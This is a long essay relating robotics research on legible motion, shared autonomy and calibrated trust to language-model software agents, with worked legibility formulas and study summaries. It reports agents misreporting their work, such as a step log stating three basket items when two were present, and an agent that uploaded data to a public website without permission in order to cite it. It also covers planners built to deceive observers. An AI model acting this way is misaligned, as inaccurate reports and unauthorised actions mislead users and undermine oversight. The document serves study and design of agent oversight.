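# Legible motion, shared autonomy and trust: what robotics research teaches about language-model agents

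## From robot arms to software agents: the problems they share and the assumptions that differ

Human-robot interaction is the branch of robotics that studies how people and robots work together. Its researchers have spent decades on machines that move close to a person or act on a person's behalf, such as assistive arms, surgical robots and manipulators in orbit. They have had to work out how a machine can show what it is about to do, how it can share control with a person and hand control back, and how much people should trust it.

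Software agents raise the same problems as robot arms, although they have no body. A software agent is a language model that works on a user's task by using tools, such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. An agent that uses the same screens, clicks and keystrokes as a person is called a computer-use agent. Designers of software agents can borrow from robotics, but many robotics methods rely on assumptions that hold for an arm at a table and often fail for an agent in a browser.

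### Four questions about a cup and a plane ticket

A person sits at a table beside a robot arm that has just picked up a cup and may be about to hand it over or set it down. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle et al., 2026) describes this as a case where a robot can execute its task correctly and still fail the person, because its intent becomes clear too late for the two to coordinate.

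A traveller whose meeting has moved by a day asks a software agent to rebook the trip. The agent logs in to the airline's site and opens the booking. It may be about to change the ticket, or to cancel it and buy a new one. The first few clicks are the same either way, so the traveller, like the person at the table, cannot yet tell which it will do.

Robot arms and software agents also share the problem of who decides when the person and the machine conflict. If the person at the table holds a joystick, the arm's controller may steer towards the shelf while the person pushes towards the table. Roboticists use the term arbitration for the rule that sets how much the person and the machine each determine each action. The traveller faces a similar conflict when the cheapest flight, which they asked for, lands an hour after their meeting starts. Either the agent or the traveller then has to choose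 between the lowest fare and arriving on time.

A handoff is a transfer of control between machine and person during a task, in either direction. A robot arm may stop short of an obstacle and leave the person to finish the movement with a joystick, or a software agent may reach a payment page and wait for the user. A badly timed handoff puts the person in charge of a situation they have not been following.

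The remaining problem is how far to trust the machine. After forty cups without a spill, the person at the table starts to look away. Whether that is sensible depends on how reliably the arm handles the current cup, which is full of hot tea. Calibrated trust matches the machine's reliability in the situation at hand, so the person relies on it when it is right and steps in when it is wrong. Pagliarani and colleagues separate trust, which belongs to the person and varies with experience and context, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the machine and its context of use. A friendlier voice might raise the traveller's trust in the agent without making its bookings more accurate.

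### Legibility and predictability

Roboticists distinguish legibility from predictability, though everyday English treats them as the same. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the behaviour so far. Predictability is how well behaviour matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

The difference between legibility and predictability lies in what the observer knows at the start. Suppose two cups stand side by side, and the arm swings wide to the left before closing on the left-hand one. The swing shows the target early to someone who didn't know it, but surprises someone who did and expected a straight reach. Pagliarani and colleagues note that exaggerated motion can increase legibility while reducing predictability. Both properties have mathematical definitions based on a model of what the observer expects.

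A software agent's user can know the agent's overall goal without knowing its specific target within the same task. A traveller whose agent is booking a trip knows the overall goal, so the agent is behaving predictably when it opens the hotel booking next. But the traveller doesn't know which of nine possible flights the agent is going to choose, and only legible behaviour helps with that.

### From supervisory control to shared autonomy

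The question of who decides has a long history in robotics, much of it in space. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, begins with Ferrell and Sheridan, who proposed supervisory control for settings where a person could not steer a machine directly, for example because of a long signal delay. An operator who steers a distant arm by hand has to move, wait to see the result, and move again. Under supervisory control, the operator sends a goal, and an autonomous routine at the far end carries it out. In practice, the term soon came to cover many kinds of remote operation.

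The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, during work on a subsystem for autonomous control. The first shared-control systems were meant for space-station operations, and operators directed them at a lower level than sending goals. The computer monitored the operator's inputs, inferred the intended task, and adjusted the control actions to fit a plan for that task. Writers at the time classed shared control as one form of supervisory control, alongside traded control, in which person and machine take turns.

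Shared autonomy came nearly twenty years later. An early example was ROTEX, the Robot Technology Experiment of the German aerospace centre DLR, a space robot from the early 1990s that used its own sensors to correct its movements during small jobs such as turning a shaft. Engineers divided the work between human and robot because the space robots of these decades could not reliably operate with full autonomy, and delay and poor perception ruled out more direct control.

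"Shared control" and "shared autonomy" both describe an arrangement in which a person's input and a machine's own decisions jointly determine the action. Early authors used the terms interchangeably, but later ones tried to distinguish them. A survey by Selvaggio and others reserved "shared control" for systems whose level of autonomy the person adjusts by hand, and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust it automatically. More recently, Hagenow and colleagues, including Selvaggio, returned to using the terms interchangeably because the ideas and methods overlap so heavily.

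The designer of a shared-autonomy system has to decide how the person gives input, what the machine can do by itself, and which arbitration rule combines the two. Hagenow and colleagues counted how researchers made these choices in 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024. Joysticks, keyboards and other direct controls appeared in 54 papers, and haptic devices, which transmit forces to the user's hand, in 44. Only 4 papers took commands in language. Thirty-two papers used blending, in which the system mixes the person's command with its own, and 12 used traded control. The typical person in this literature has a hand on a device, whereas the user of a language-model agent may type a request and leave.

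### What software agents do at the end of 2026

*A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous language-model agent by its loop of perception, reasoning and action. Roughly, the traveller's agent takes in the current web page, generates text to work out a next step, and clicks or types. It repeats this with each resulting page until the task is finished or something stops it.

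OpenAI's Dots, personal agents launched in September 2026 for the company's more expensive plans, are a current example. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They compete with Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI also advertises Dots for travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, so the rebooked trip is an ordinary use.

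Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot runs on its own cloud computer, with its own browser, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. It keeps working after the user leaves the chat and can start tasks unprompted. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the price of a television drops by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot notices the sale, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.

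The product has features that address each of the four questions to some extent. The Activity View screen lets the user watch ongoing work and redirect it. Custom Rules can block particular actions or require an approval, which means the agent stops until the user allows a plan or an action. Background research that the Dot starts itself uses read-only tools, and the user must always handle password changes. To make a purchase, the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card, and approves with a security check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Steele adds that OpenAI intends to give the agents more control over time. The user can also pause a Dot at any moment, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

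These are the controls as OpenAI describes them. Activity View helps only users who open it, and people who delegate a job so they can do something else have little reason to open it.

Roboticists would call this mostly supervisory control, the oldest of the arrangements, with a little traded control at the payment and password screens. But the traveller delegates for a different reason. Operators on the ground supervised space robots because they could not steer them directly, whereas the traveller could rebook the flight by hand in twenty minutes but would rather not. Watching the machine was also the operator's job, while the traveller is away at lunch and isn't watching the agent.

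### Six assumptions that may not carry over

The table sets six assumptions that are common in the robotics work beside the usual situation of a software agent.

| Assumption in the robotics work | Usual situation of a software agent |
|---|---|
| **The observer sees the whole action.** The person is beside the arm and watches it from start to finish. | The agent works on a remote computer, often while the user is away. The user sees a trace: the record of plans, actions, explanations and screenshots that the agent shows. |
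| **The possible goals are few and known.** The arm is reaching for one of the cups on the table. | The request is open-ended. "Rebook my trip" leaves the airline, the price limit and the hotel unstated, and the user may not have settled them. |
| **The person gives input continuously.** A joystick sends a fresh reading many times a second. | The user writes one instruction, then sends an occasional correction or approval. |
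| **Actions are continuous and can be averaged.** A point halfway between two hand positions is also a hand position. | Many actions are all-or-nothing. The agent sends the email or does not, and buys one ticket or another. |
| **Mistakes show at once.** The arm veers towards the wrong cup in full view. | A mistake may surface days later, in a place where the user was not looking. |
| **The machine's message is its movement.** The reach both does the job and shows what the job is. | The agent does the job with clicks and tool calls and describes it in words, and the description can be wrong. |

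These are tendencies, with exceptions in both columns. A user can watch a computer-use agent click through a website. A designer can reduce an open-ended request to three candidate flights, which gives roughly the small set of goals that the robotics methods need. Two price limits have a midpoint because they are numbers. On the robotics side, traded control needs no averaging, and movement sometimes communicates poorly. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot that hesitates may be acting with caution, yielding, replanning or failing.

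The assumption that fails most plainly for software agents is that a person's input can be averaged with the machine's. If the person pushes a robot arm 20 centimetres to the left and the controller computes 10, a blend of 15 is a real movement and often a sensible one. But an agent can't book the average of a Tuesday morning flight and a Wednesday afternoon flight. It has to pick one or ask, so methods that depend on blending need a substitute for it before they can be applied to such choices.

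When mistakes become visible late and nobody is watching, each problem makes the other worse. A person who sees a robot arm drift towards the wrong cup can push it back while it is still half a metre away. If a software agent books a ticket for the wrong Thursday, the confirmation page looks just like the one for the right date, and the traveller may learn of the error only at check-in, after the free cancellation period has ended. In this respect, software agents are harder to supervise than robot arms.

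The gap between what an agent reports and what it does may be the most difficult problem of all. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend making a robot understandable mainly through its motion, with other signals as a complement. That advice works because the motion is the action. Most users of a software agent will read its summary instead of replaying its clicks, and the agent produces that summary separately from its actions. It can report that it has moved a hotel booking to new dates when it has only opened the page for changing them.

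### Tested findings and analogies

Few studies directly test a robotics finding on a software agent. Work that connects the two fields tends instead to apply language models to robots. Hagenow and colleagues found language models in 3 of the 195 papers they reviewed, all of them about robots, and the most common uses were to specify a task or to infer what the user wanted. Their count covers three robotics venues, so it would miss experiments published in human-computer interaction journals.

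In a 2025 position paper, Zou and colleagues argue that evaluations of systems in which people and software agents work together concentrate on the agent's accuracy and often ignore the burden on the person. They also say that current methods fail to capture how trust develops or how transparent the agent is. They don't back this criticism with a systematic count, but researchers would need these neglected measures to test the lessons from robotics.

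Any claim that a lesson carries over from robots to software agents therefore needs a label. We call it tested if someone has measured the same relation with software agents, whether or not they had robots in mind, and an analogy if no one has. For example, people guess a robot arm's target sooner when the arm moves legibly. By analogy, a traveller might catch a wrong booking sooner if the agent named its chosen flight at the start. To test this, someone would have to vary when agents name the flight and count the wrong bookings that users catch.

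## How a robot shows its goal through movement

People guess a robot arm's target from the shape of its reach, and a planner can choose a shape that makes the guess easier. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives the mathematics for this. When two cups are close together, the most expected reach for one begins almost exactly like the most expected reach for the other, so moving as people expect does not make the robot's intention clear, though roboticists had often assumed it would.

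### From efficient movement to a probable goal

The model is based on a finding from psychology that people expect others, including robots, to pursue their goals efficiently. A planner can represent this expectation by giving every possible path a cost, C, which is lower for paths an observer would consider more efficient. If people expect a hand to go straight to its target, C can be the length of the path.

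An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest path to it. Other paths become less predictable as their cost rises:

Predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

Each extra unit of cost divides this score by about 2.7, so a slightly crooked reach is still fairly predictable, but a very crooked one scores close to zero.

For legibility, the observer has to reason from the movement to the goal. Suppose the arm has moved from its start, S, to a point Q, and the observer wants to know how probable each goal G is. Bayes' rule gives

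P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is how probable the goal seemed before the arm moved. The other factor is how likely an arm heading for G would be to start out this way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive it by weighting every path from S to G by exp(−C). The factor is the share of the total weight that belongs to paths beginning with the movement already seen.

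Nobody can add up infinitely many paths one by one, so they approximate each total using its cheapest path. If V(A→B) is the cost of the cheapest path from A to B, the result is

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V(Q→G)) / exp(−V(S→G))

where Z makes the probabilities of all the goals sum to one. The numerator contains the cost of the movement so far plus the cheapest way to finish it. The denominator contains the cost of the best path from the start. A goal is therefore probable if the arm has wasted little effort on the way to it.

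The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out. This leaves V(S→G) − V(Q→G), the progress the arm has made towards each goal. In this approximation, only the arm's current position matters, not the route it took to get there.

### A worked example

In this example, the cost function is path length, and both goals are equally probable at the start. The arm begins at (0, 0). Its true goal is at (1, 4), and the other goal is at (−1, 4). Both are 4.12 units from the start, so the observer only needs to compare the remaining distances to the two goals.

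Halfway along the straight path, at (0.5, 2), the arm is 2.06 from the true goal and 2.50 from the other. The true goal's probability is exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)), or 0.61, which is barely better than chance. The table compares this midpoint with two detours, each made of two straight segments.

| Path goes through | Length compared with the straight path | Distance left to the true goal | Distance left to the other goal | Probability of the true goal |
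|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | the same | 2.06 | 2.50 | 0.61 |
| (1.5, 2) | 11% longer | 2.06 | 3.20 | 0.76 |
| (3, 2) | 56% longer | 2.83 | 4.47 | 0.84 |

The first detour makes the path 11% longer and raises the probability from 0.61 to 0.76. The larger detour adds five times as much length but raises the probability by only another 0.08.

These figures depend on scale. If every distance were half as long, the probability at the middle of the straight path would fall from 0.61 to 0.55, since heading for the wrong cup would waste less effort. Dragan and Srinivasa observe the same effect in their planner, which needs to exaggerate its motion more for nearby targets.

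### The legibility score

A good guess is worth more early in a movement, when the observer still has time to act on it. The legibility score is therefore an average of the true goal's probability over the whole movement, with early moments weighted more:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A common choice for the weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement, so the weight falls steadily from T to zero. With this weight and constant speed, the straight path in the example scores about 0.58 for legibility and the detour through (1.5, 2) about 0.64. However, the detour's predictability score is only about 65% of the straight path's.

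Dragan and Srinivasa tested both scores with 432 people recruited online. Each person watched videos of one character reaching for one of two nearby targets. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human with the head cropped out of the picture. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a measure that combined speed and accuracy, the legible movements scored 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

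Other participants knew the target, imagined the movement they expected, and rated how well each video matched it. The predictable movement scored 0.8 points higher on average on a seven-point scale, but for HERB it matched expectations no better than the legible one. Both effects were small. The test supports the distinction between legibility and predictability, but gives less support to the cost function that the model used for a real robot.

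### The limit on exaggeration

In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa used the legibility score to plan motion. Their planner starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that raises the score fastest. As the path changes, the arm begins to swing away from the wrong target, much as an animator exaggerates a character's gesture, although nobody programmed it to exaggerate.

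The planner can also exaggerate a movement too much. It used a measure of efficiency based on squared speed, and with two goals this lets the score keep rising as the path bulges further outwards. In the model, the arm must be heading for one of the listed goals, but a person who sees a bizarre movement may conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else entirely.

Dragan and Srinivasa's solution is to cap the cost of the whole path at β, so the planner maximises legibility only among paths with C(path) ≤ β. In the worked example, a cap of 5 would allow the detour through (1.5, 2), which is 4.56 long, and exclude the one through (3, 2), which is 6.43 long.

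To find a useful cap, they recruited 320 people online and kept 297 valid responses. Each person saw a dot move towards one of two goals, along either the predictable path or a legible path with β set to 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 or 320. Viewers stopped the 28-second video when they felt confident of the goal. Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. Average legibility peaked at a β of 40, and further exaggeration brought no benefit.

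Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to fall at the highest settings, but it did not fall significantly. With β at 320, however, people tended either to answer almost immediately or to wait until the end, so the measure could have missed confusion in the middle of the movement.

In a follow-up, 90 people watched half of a movement, then named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence and accuracy were higher with β at 40 than with the predictable path or with β at 320. People who saw the path with β at 320 were much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. The paper reports a p-value of 0.45 for the difference in confidence between β at 40 and β at 320, which is probably a misprint for 0.045, given the test statistic beside it.

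The cap of 40 applies to one dot in one scene. A designer would have to find a new cap for another robot or for targets at other distances.

### The tea-order experiment

In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people fill tea orders alongside a real two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four coloured cups while the person collected the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. The person couldn't start until they had worked out which cup the robot was fetching.

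Each round had four orders. The robot took the two front cups first and then the two back cups, so people had to guess only on the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, which made the first order unambiguous. The back cups were close together and further from the robot, so the third order was the main test of how well the robot's movement showed its goal.

Everyone worked with three types of motion, in an order that the researchers balanced across participants:

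- **Functional motion** reached the cup without hitting anything. It came from a planner that samples arm positions at random until it finds a way through, and the arm often twisted and turned.
- **Predictable motion** took an efficient, direct path.
- **Legible motion** maximised the legibility score.

All the movements took the same amount of time. The researchers generated several functional paths for each cup and used the least legible one, so the experiment shows functional motion at its worst. The comparison between legible and predictable motion is fairer, and if anything it favoured predictable motion, because participants had practised with it beforehand.

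The main measure was coordination time, the time from when the robot started moving until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the ambiguous order, coordination time was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. On the unambiguous order, coordination time did not differ between legible and predictable motion.

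Total task time ran from the robot's first movement until the last ingredient touched the tray. Fifteen people finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not significant (p = 0.27). Videos showed that some people guessed the cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which lost some of the time they had gained. The robot was also slower than the people at its share of the work, so they would not have completed the order sooner by guessing faster.

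The researchers had also planned to measure how long the person and robot moved at the same time. This third measure was uninformative because participants worked while the robot was still moving, even when its motion was erratic. They complained more about the difficulty of coordinating with functional motion than about safety.

Participants also rated fluency, trust, comfort and the robot's capability. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion on these scales, but the differences were not statistically significant. When participants had to choose which type of motion was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred, they clearly favored legible motion, with 12 of the 18 preferring it overall.

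Surprisingly, people tended to rate the legible motion as closer to what they had expected than the predictable motion was. Some wrongly described the predictable motion as inefficient or as heading for the wrong cup at first. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people mistook the motion that made their job easier for the one they had expected.

To check this, they showed videos online to 16 people who did not have to guess the robot's goal. The viewers first imagined how the robot would reach for the cup, then chose the video that matched. They picked the predictable motion about 70% of the time. Asking people whether a machine behaved as expected can therefore give a misleading measure of predictability if the machine has already helped them.

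People also saw intentions where there were none. A random planner had produced the functional motion, but some people thought the robot was playing with them or searching for a cup, and one said that it "tricked me".

In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, the 2015 thesis that collects this work, Dragan calls the task contrived and notes that in practice people would have many more than four orders in which to adapt to a robot. The need for legibility would then decline somewhat, but it would not vanish, because people exaggerate their movements for each other even though human movement is familiar to them.

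### Where the method runs into trouble

The planner's cost function has to match what the observer expects, and observers differ. After HERB's odd result in the 432-person study, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five people how they thought the robot would reach for a bottle, and each imagined a different movement. One thought HERB would move a single joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the other object for support. A planner with one fixed cost function would be wrong for most of them. It could learn the function from an observer's demonstrations, but that is difficult for an arm with many joints.

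Exaggerating a movement may not help when there are more than two possible goals. If three cups stand in a row and the arm is reaching for the middle one, a swing to either side suggests the wrong cup, so the most legible path is the direct one. Legibility can also conflict with caution when there are obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulated scenes, the planner moved the path closer to an obstacle than people would expect, because that side was further from the wrong target.

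Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested how legible a robot's motion remains on a crowded table. Forty people watched real robots reach for objects, first among 5 in a row and then among 20 in a cluttered arrangement. The robots paused during each reach so that participants could rank their guesses about the target. The researchers compared an established legible planner with a new one that treats every wrong object as a repelling force.

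Participants guessed the robot's goal much less accurately on the cluttered table with both planners. The new planner did significantly better than the other one there, but only about as well on the tidy table, so a test on the tidy table alone would not have shown the difference. Many participants still found the new planner's sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother movements.

How clearly a movement shows the robot's goal also depends on what the observer can see. In Dragan's thesis, a swing that is clear to someone facing the robot is much less clear to someone standing beside it. The planner can correct for this by calculating the cost from the observer's viewpoint. If something hides part of the path, the planner exaggerates the motion in the part that the observer can see.

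### The same mathematics can deceive

The legibility score contains a term for the true goal, which a designer can replace with a false one. The planner will then find the path that best convinces people that the robot is pursuing the false goal. Dragan describes three ways to mislead an observer. The arm can head for a decoy, switch back and forth between goals, or make the goals look equally probable for as long as possible.

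Dragan compared these strategies using videos of a moving disc and 313 valid online responses. The decoy path misled people most, followed by the ambiguous path. This agreed with the model, in which the decoy path keeps the true goal's probability lowest. In a second study, with 120 people, a deceptive reach by HERB's arm misled observers far more than a predictable one. Even when the arm turned towards the real target, some viewers thought it was only adjusting its angle.

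In a final experiment, 12 people played a game in which they had to grab the bottle that the robot was reaching for. After two honest practice rounds, the robot deceived them. They then rated it as a better opponent and trusted it less. Five of the 12 did not think the robot had intended to deceive them, and some of those five attributed the odd movement to how the arm worked. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that people can miss deception in movement even after they lose a point because of it.

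*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends this work to several observers at once, describing a planner whose paths can inform some observers while misleading others. Designers might have good uses for this in sport or games. If an assistant used such a planner, a movement that was clear to one person would not be evidence that the assistant was being honest with everyone else.

### Exaggerating only when the scene is ambiguous

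The tea-order experiment found no benefit from legible motion when the cups were far apart, so an arm that always exaggerates will often waste time and energy. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (Jacquet Crétides, Abrini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when exaggeration is worthwhile. It uses a diffusion policy, a model that learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into a movement.

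In this system, a scene is ambiguous if, on the efficient path, the true goal's probability does not exceed a rival's by a set margin. Calculating this continuously would be slow, so as a shortcut the system draws an ellipse between the robot and its target and checks whether another object lies inside. If so, a small added network steers the movement towards a legible style, and if not, another steers it towards an efficient one.

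In simulated reaching, each method's score combined its distance from the wrong object with its efficiency. In ambiguous scenes, the new system scored 0.58, close to the 0.61 of a method that always exaggerates its movements. In clear scenes, it scored 0.74, against 0.43 for the exaggerating method and 0.61 for an ordinary diffusion policy. Results for a wheeled robot were similar.

These scores somewhat overstate how well the system performs, because the scoring formula follows roughly the same rule as the system. Both give more weight to distance from the wrong object when the goals are close together and to efficiency when they are far apart. Jacquet Crétides and colleagues also ran the system on a real arm, but they have not yet tested whether people understand the movements better.

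Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, let the designer set a robot's legibility on a continuous scale. A setting of −1 produces the most ambiguous movement, 0 the predictable one and 1 the most legible, so the designer can select deliberate ambiguity as easily as clarity. In simulated reaching tasks, measured legibility rose smoothly with the setting, and at 1 it matched an existing method that only produces highly legible movements. This study did not use human observers either.

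### Legible behaviour in discrete tasks

An arm can bend its path by a centimetre, but many tasks consist of separate steps. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, carry the legibility score over to such plans. For each possible goal, they compare the cost of the cheapest plan with the cost of the cheapest plan that includes the steps observed so far:

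R = cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that includes the observed steps

For each goal, R equals 1 if the steps fit an optimal plan for that goal and falls as they become more wasteful. The observer's probability for each goal is proportional to its prior times exp(R/τ), where a smaller τ represents an observer who reacts more strongly to waste. The legibility of a plan after n steps depends on the probability the observer then gives the true goal. A weighted average over all the steps lets the designer give early ones more importance.

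Persiani and Hellström stress that the observer may understand the task differently from the planner, so a legibility score has to use the plan as the observer would understand it. On standard planning problems, they found that legible plans were usually less efficient, and that some problems left little room to make plans more legible.

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses a simpler calculation for a single action, comparing how likely the action would be under the intended goal with how likely it would be under the closest alternative goal. This takes little enough computation for a robot to do at every step, since it does not require planning the rest of the task.

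In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) tested whether legible choices help a team of simulated agents. A leader and a follower had to collect six food items on a grid, and both had to be present to pick up each one. Only the leader knew the order, so the follower had to infer the next item from the leader's moves. In one condition the leader took efficient routes, and in the other it preferred moves that distinguished its target from the other items.

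The experiment covered seven grids, from 5×5 to 20×20 squares, with 250 simulations per condition on each. On grids up to 8×8, the follower identified each item half a step to one step sooner with a legible leader, though the difference on the smallest grid was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). On the three larger grids, it identified each item roughly 8 to 17 steps sooner. Teams with a legible leader also finished the task in significantly fewer steps on five of the seven grids, and in about the same number on the other two.

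The benefit was smaller in a second task, where two hunters chased seven prey that could run away. On a 10×10 grid, the team with a legible leader took about 90 steps and the team with an efficient leader about 113. On 15×15 and 20×20 grids, the two teams took about the same number of steps, and on the largest grid a legible leader did not help the follower identify the next prey any sooner. Faria and colleagues suggest that the efficient leader's direct pursuit gave the prey less chance to cluster, which made up for its less obvious intentions.

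These simulations show that discrete choices can communicate a goal, but the follower was easy to communicate with. It used Bayesian inference over a known list of targets, much like the observer that the leader's method assumes. The human studies ran into trouble because people's expectations differed from those of the assumed observer.

### A legible order of steps for a software agent

No experiment in this section had a person watching a software agent, so the lesson for such agents is an analogy. In Faria and colleagues' example of furniture assembly, someone who first collects all the pieces of a cabinet's frame shows their partner that they are building the frame, so the partner can start on the drawers. Similarly, a software agent could start with the steps that distinguish its goal from other possible goals and leave the steps common to all of them until later.

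The traveller's agent might change the existing ticket, or cancel it and buy another. In this example, each job takes at least six steps. Logging in and opening the booking fit both jobs equally well, so each job has a probability of 0.5. The agent then opens the page for changing flights. If it were going to cancel, it would have to go back, and its plan would take eight steps. R is 1 for changing and 6/8, or 0.75, for cancelling. With τ set to 0.25, the probability of a change rises to 0.73. If the agent had updated the traveller's phone number first, the traveller would have learned nothing about whether it planned to change or cancel the ticket.

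This works only if the traveller understands the website the way the agent does. Some airlines might show the fee for changing a ticket only on the cancellation page. An agent that opens that page to read the fee is being efficient, but a traveller who doesn't know the fee is there will think the agent is about to cancel. What the traveller can see also matters. In a grid experiment from *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), the observer could see only some of the squares, and the agent's absence from a visible square made one of the goals less probable. A user could likewise draw a conclusion from a step missing from an agent's trace, and that conclusion could be false if the agent took the step but the trace left it out.

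A software agent also has less freedom to exaggerate than an arm. Swinging wide takes an arm a little longer, but cancelling a hotel to signal a change of dates could cost the traveller money. The early, revealing steps should therefore be ones the agent can undo, such as selecting the new flight without paying for it. Pointless extra clicks might also make the user think the agent is doing something else altogether, as the extreme paths did in Dragan and Srinivasa's follow-up.

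The order of an agent's steps is least useful for showing its goal when there are many similar targets. If the agent is choosing among nine flights on one results page, every click before the selection is the same for all nine, so the traveller can know in advance which one it will pick only if the agent tells them.

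## What a software agent should show its user

A traveller cannot tell from an agent's clicks which of nine flights the agent is about to choose, so it has to use words. Words also work well for robots. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared words with movement in 78 short videos of Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In the videos, Spot was turning, passing someone, starting to move or meeting a pedestrian at a crossing. Each of 210 people watched ten videos online and predicted what Spot would do next by choosing from six options.

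In some videos Spot signalled with its body, leaning towards the side it was about to turn, stretching forward before advancing, or crouching to give way. In others it used lights, a spoken phrase such as "turning left", or the same phrase on a screen. Viewers predicted the next action correctly 14% of the time with no signal, 44% with body movement, 58% with lights, 82% with speech and 88% with text. Adding a second matching signal to the lights, speech or text did not make viewers more accurate.

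The comparison slightly favours text, because nobody had optimised Spot's gestures for legibility and the text sometimes almost repeated one of the answer options. On a real street, people may also be too far away to read a screen or may not know the language. A software agent rarely has these problems, because its user is already reading.

Viewers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. With no signal, they rated their confidence 4.7 out of 7, although they were about as accurate as random guessing. Body movement tripled their accuracy but lowered their confidence to 4.2. In some videos, Spot leaned one way while its screen showed a turn the other way. These conflicting signals lowered confidence compared with matching ones, but barely affected how much people trusted the robot to move safely.

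The main danger in borrowing from robotics here is that a software agent's words can contradict its actions. A robot arm's motion shows people where the arm really is, even when the reach is deceptive. A software agent's clearest signal is what it writes, but its plan, summary and written reasoning can differ from its clicks without looking wrong.

### What each kind of display reveals and hides

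The most detailed evidence on how people read an agent's trace comes from studies of Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent from Microsoft Research that lets people edit its plan, watch its browser and take over. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 participants each, all of whom worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, and the third used new participants.

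In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, which encouraged them to leave the agent working and come back. They asked it to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, to save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file, and to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the finished attempts, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe files and 10 of 12 aquarium answers were wrong, even though a person oversaw each one.

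Many of the errors were small and easy to miss. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated it instead. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer.

An agent can show its user a plan before it acts. Study participants often used the plan to add preferences when there was nothing yet to undo. But a plan cannot include choices that the agent discovers only while acting. For example, an aquarium's website had a box for Washington State residents to tick, which an agent is unlikely to plan for before opening the site. When the agent revised its plan midway, participants wanted to see more clearly what had changed.

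A live view of the browser is the closest thing to watching a robot arm. One participant happened to look at the right moment and saw that the agent had treated the family as non-residents. Only one other participant noticed, after a prompt from the agent. Eight of the 12 wanted to do something else while the agent worked, and a live view doesn't help a user who isn't watching. It also shows only the part of the page that is on the agent's screen. In most of the wrong recipe attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section, so a live view would not have shown them.

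A step log is still there when the user returns, but participants found the text and screenshots long and repetitive. The log can also be wrong. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket, and believed it, although the basket held only two.

Summaries are short because they leave out the steps. Several participants looked at the final result first and examined the trace only if something seemed wrong. That works when the answer is absurd, but when the total is plausible, nobody has a reason to check whether it includes an estimated youth price.

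A list of assumptions shows the user choices that a summary tends to hide, such as "the family are not Washington residents". It is useful because people can't specify everything in advance and would find it exhausting if an agent asked about every small choice. The list can still omit an assumption that nobody has identified, and the user can't easily tell whether the list is complete.

Finally, the agent can show evidence for its answer, such as a screenshot with the relevant price highlighted. The user can then check a claim in seconds but, as one participant pointed out, only against sources the agent chose.

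Evidence can also mislead when an agent creates the source it cites. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own machine. It uploaded the data to a public website without permission so that it could cite a web address, and the citation would have looked normal to a reader.

### Showing the process or the outcome

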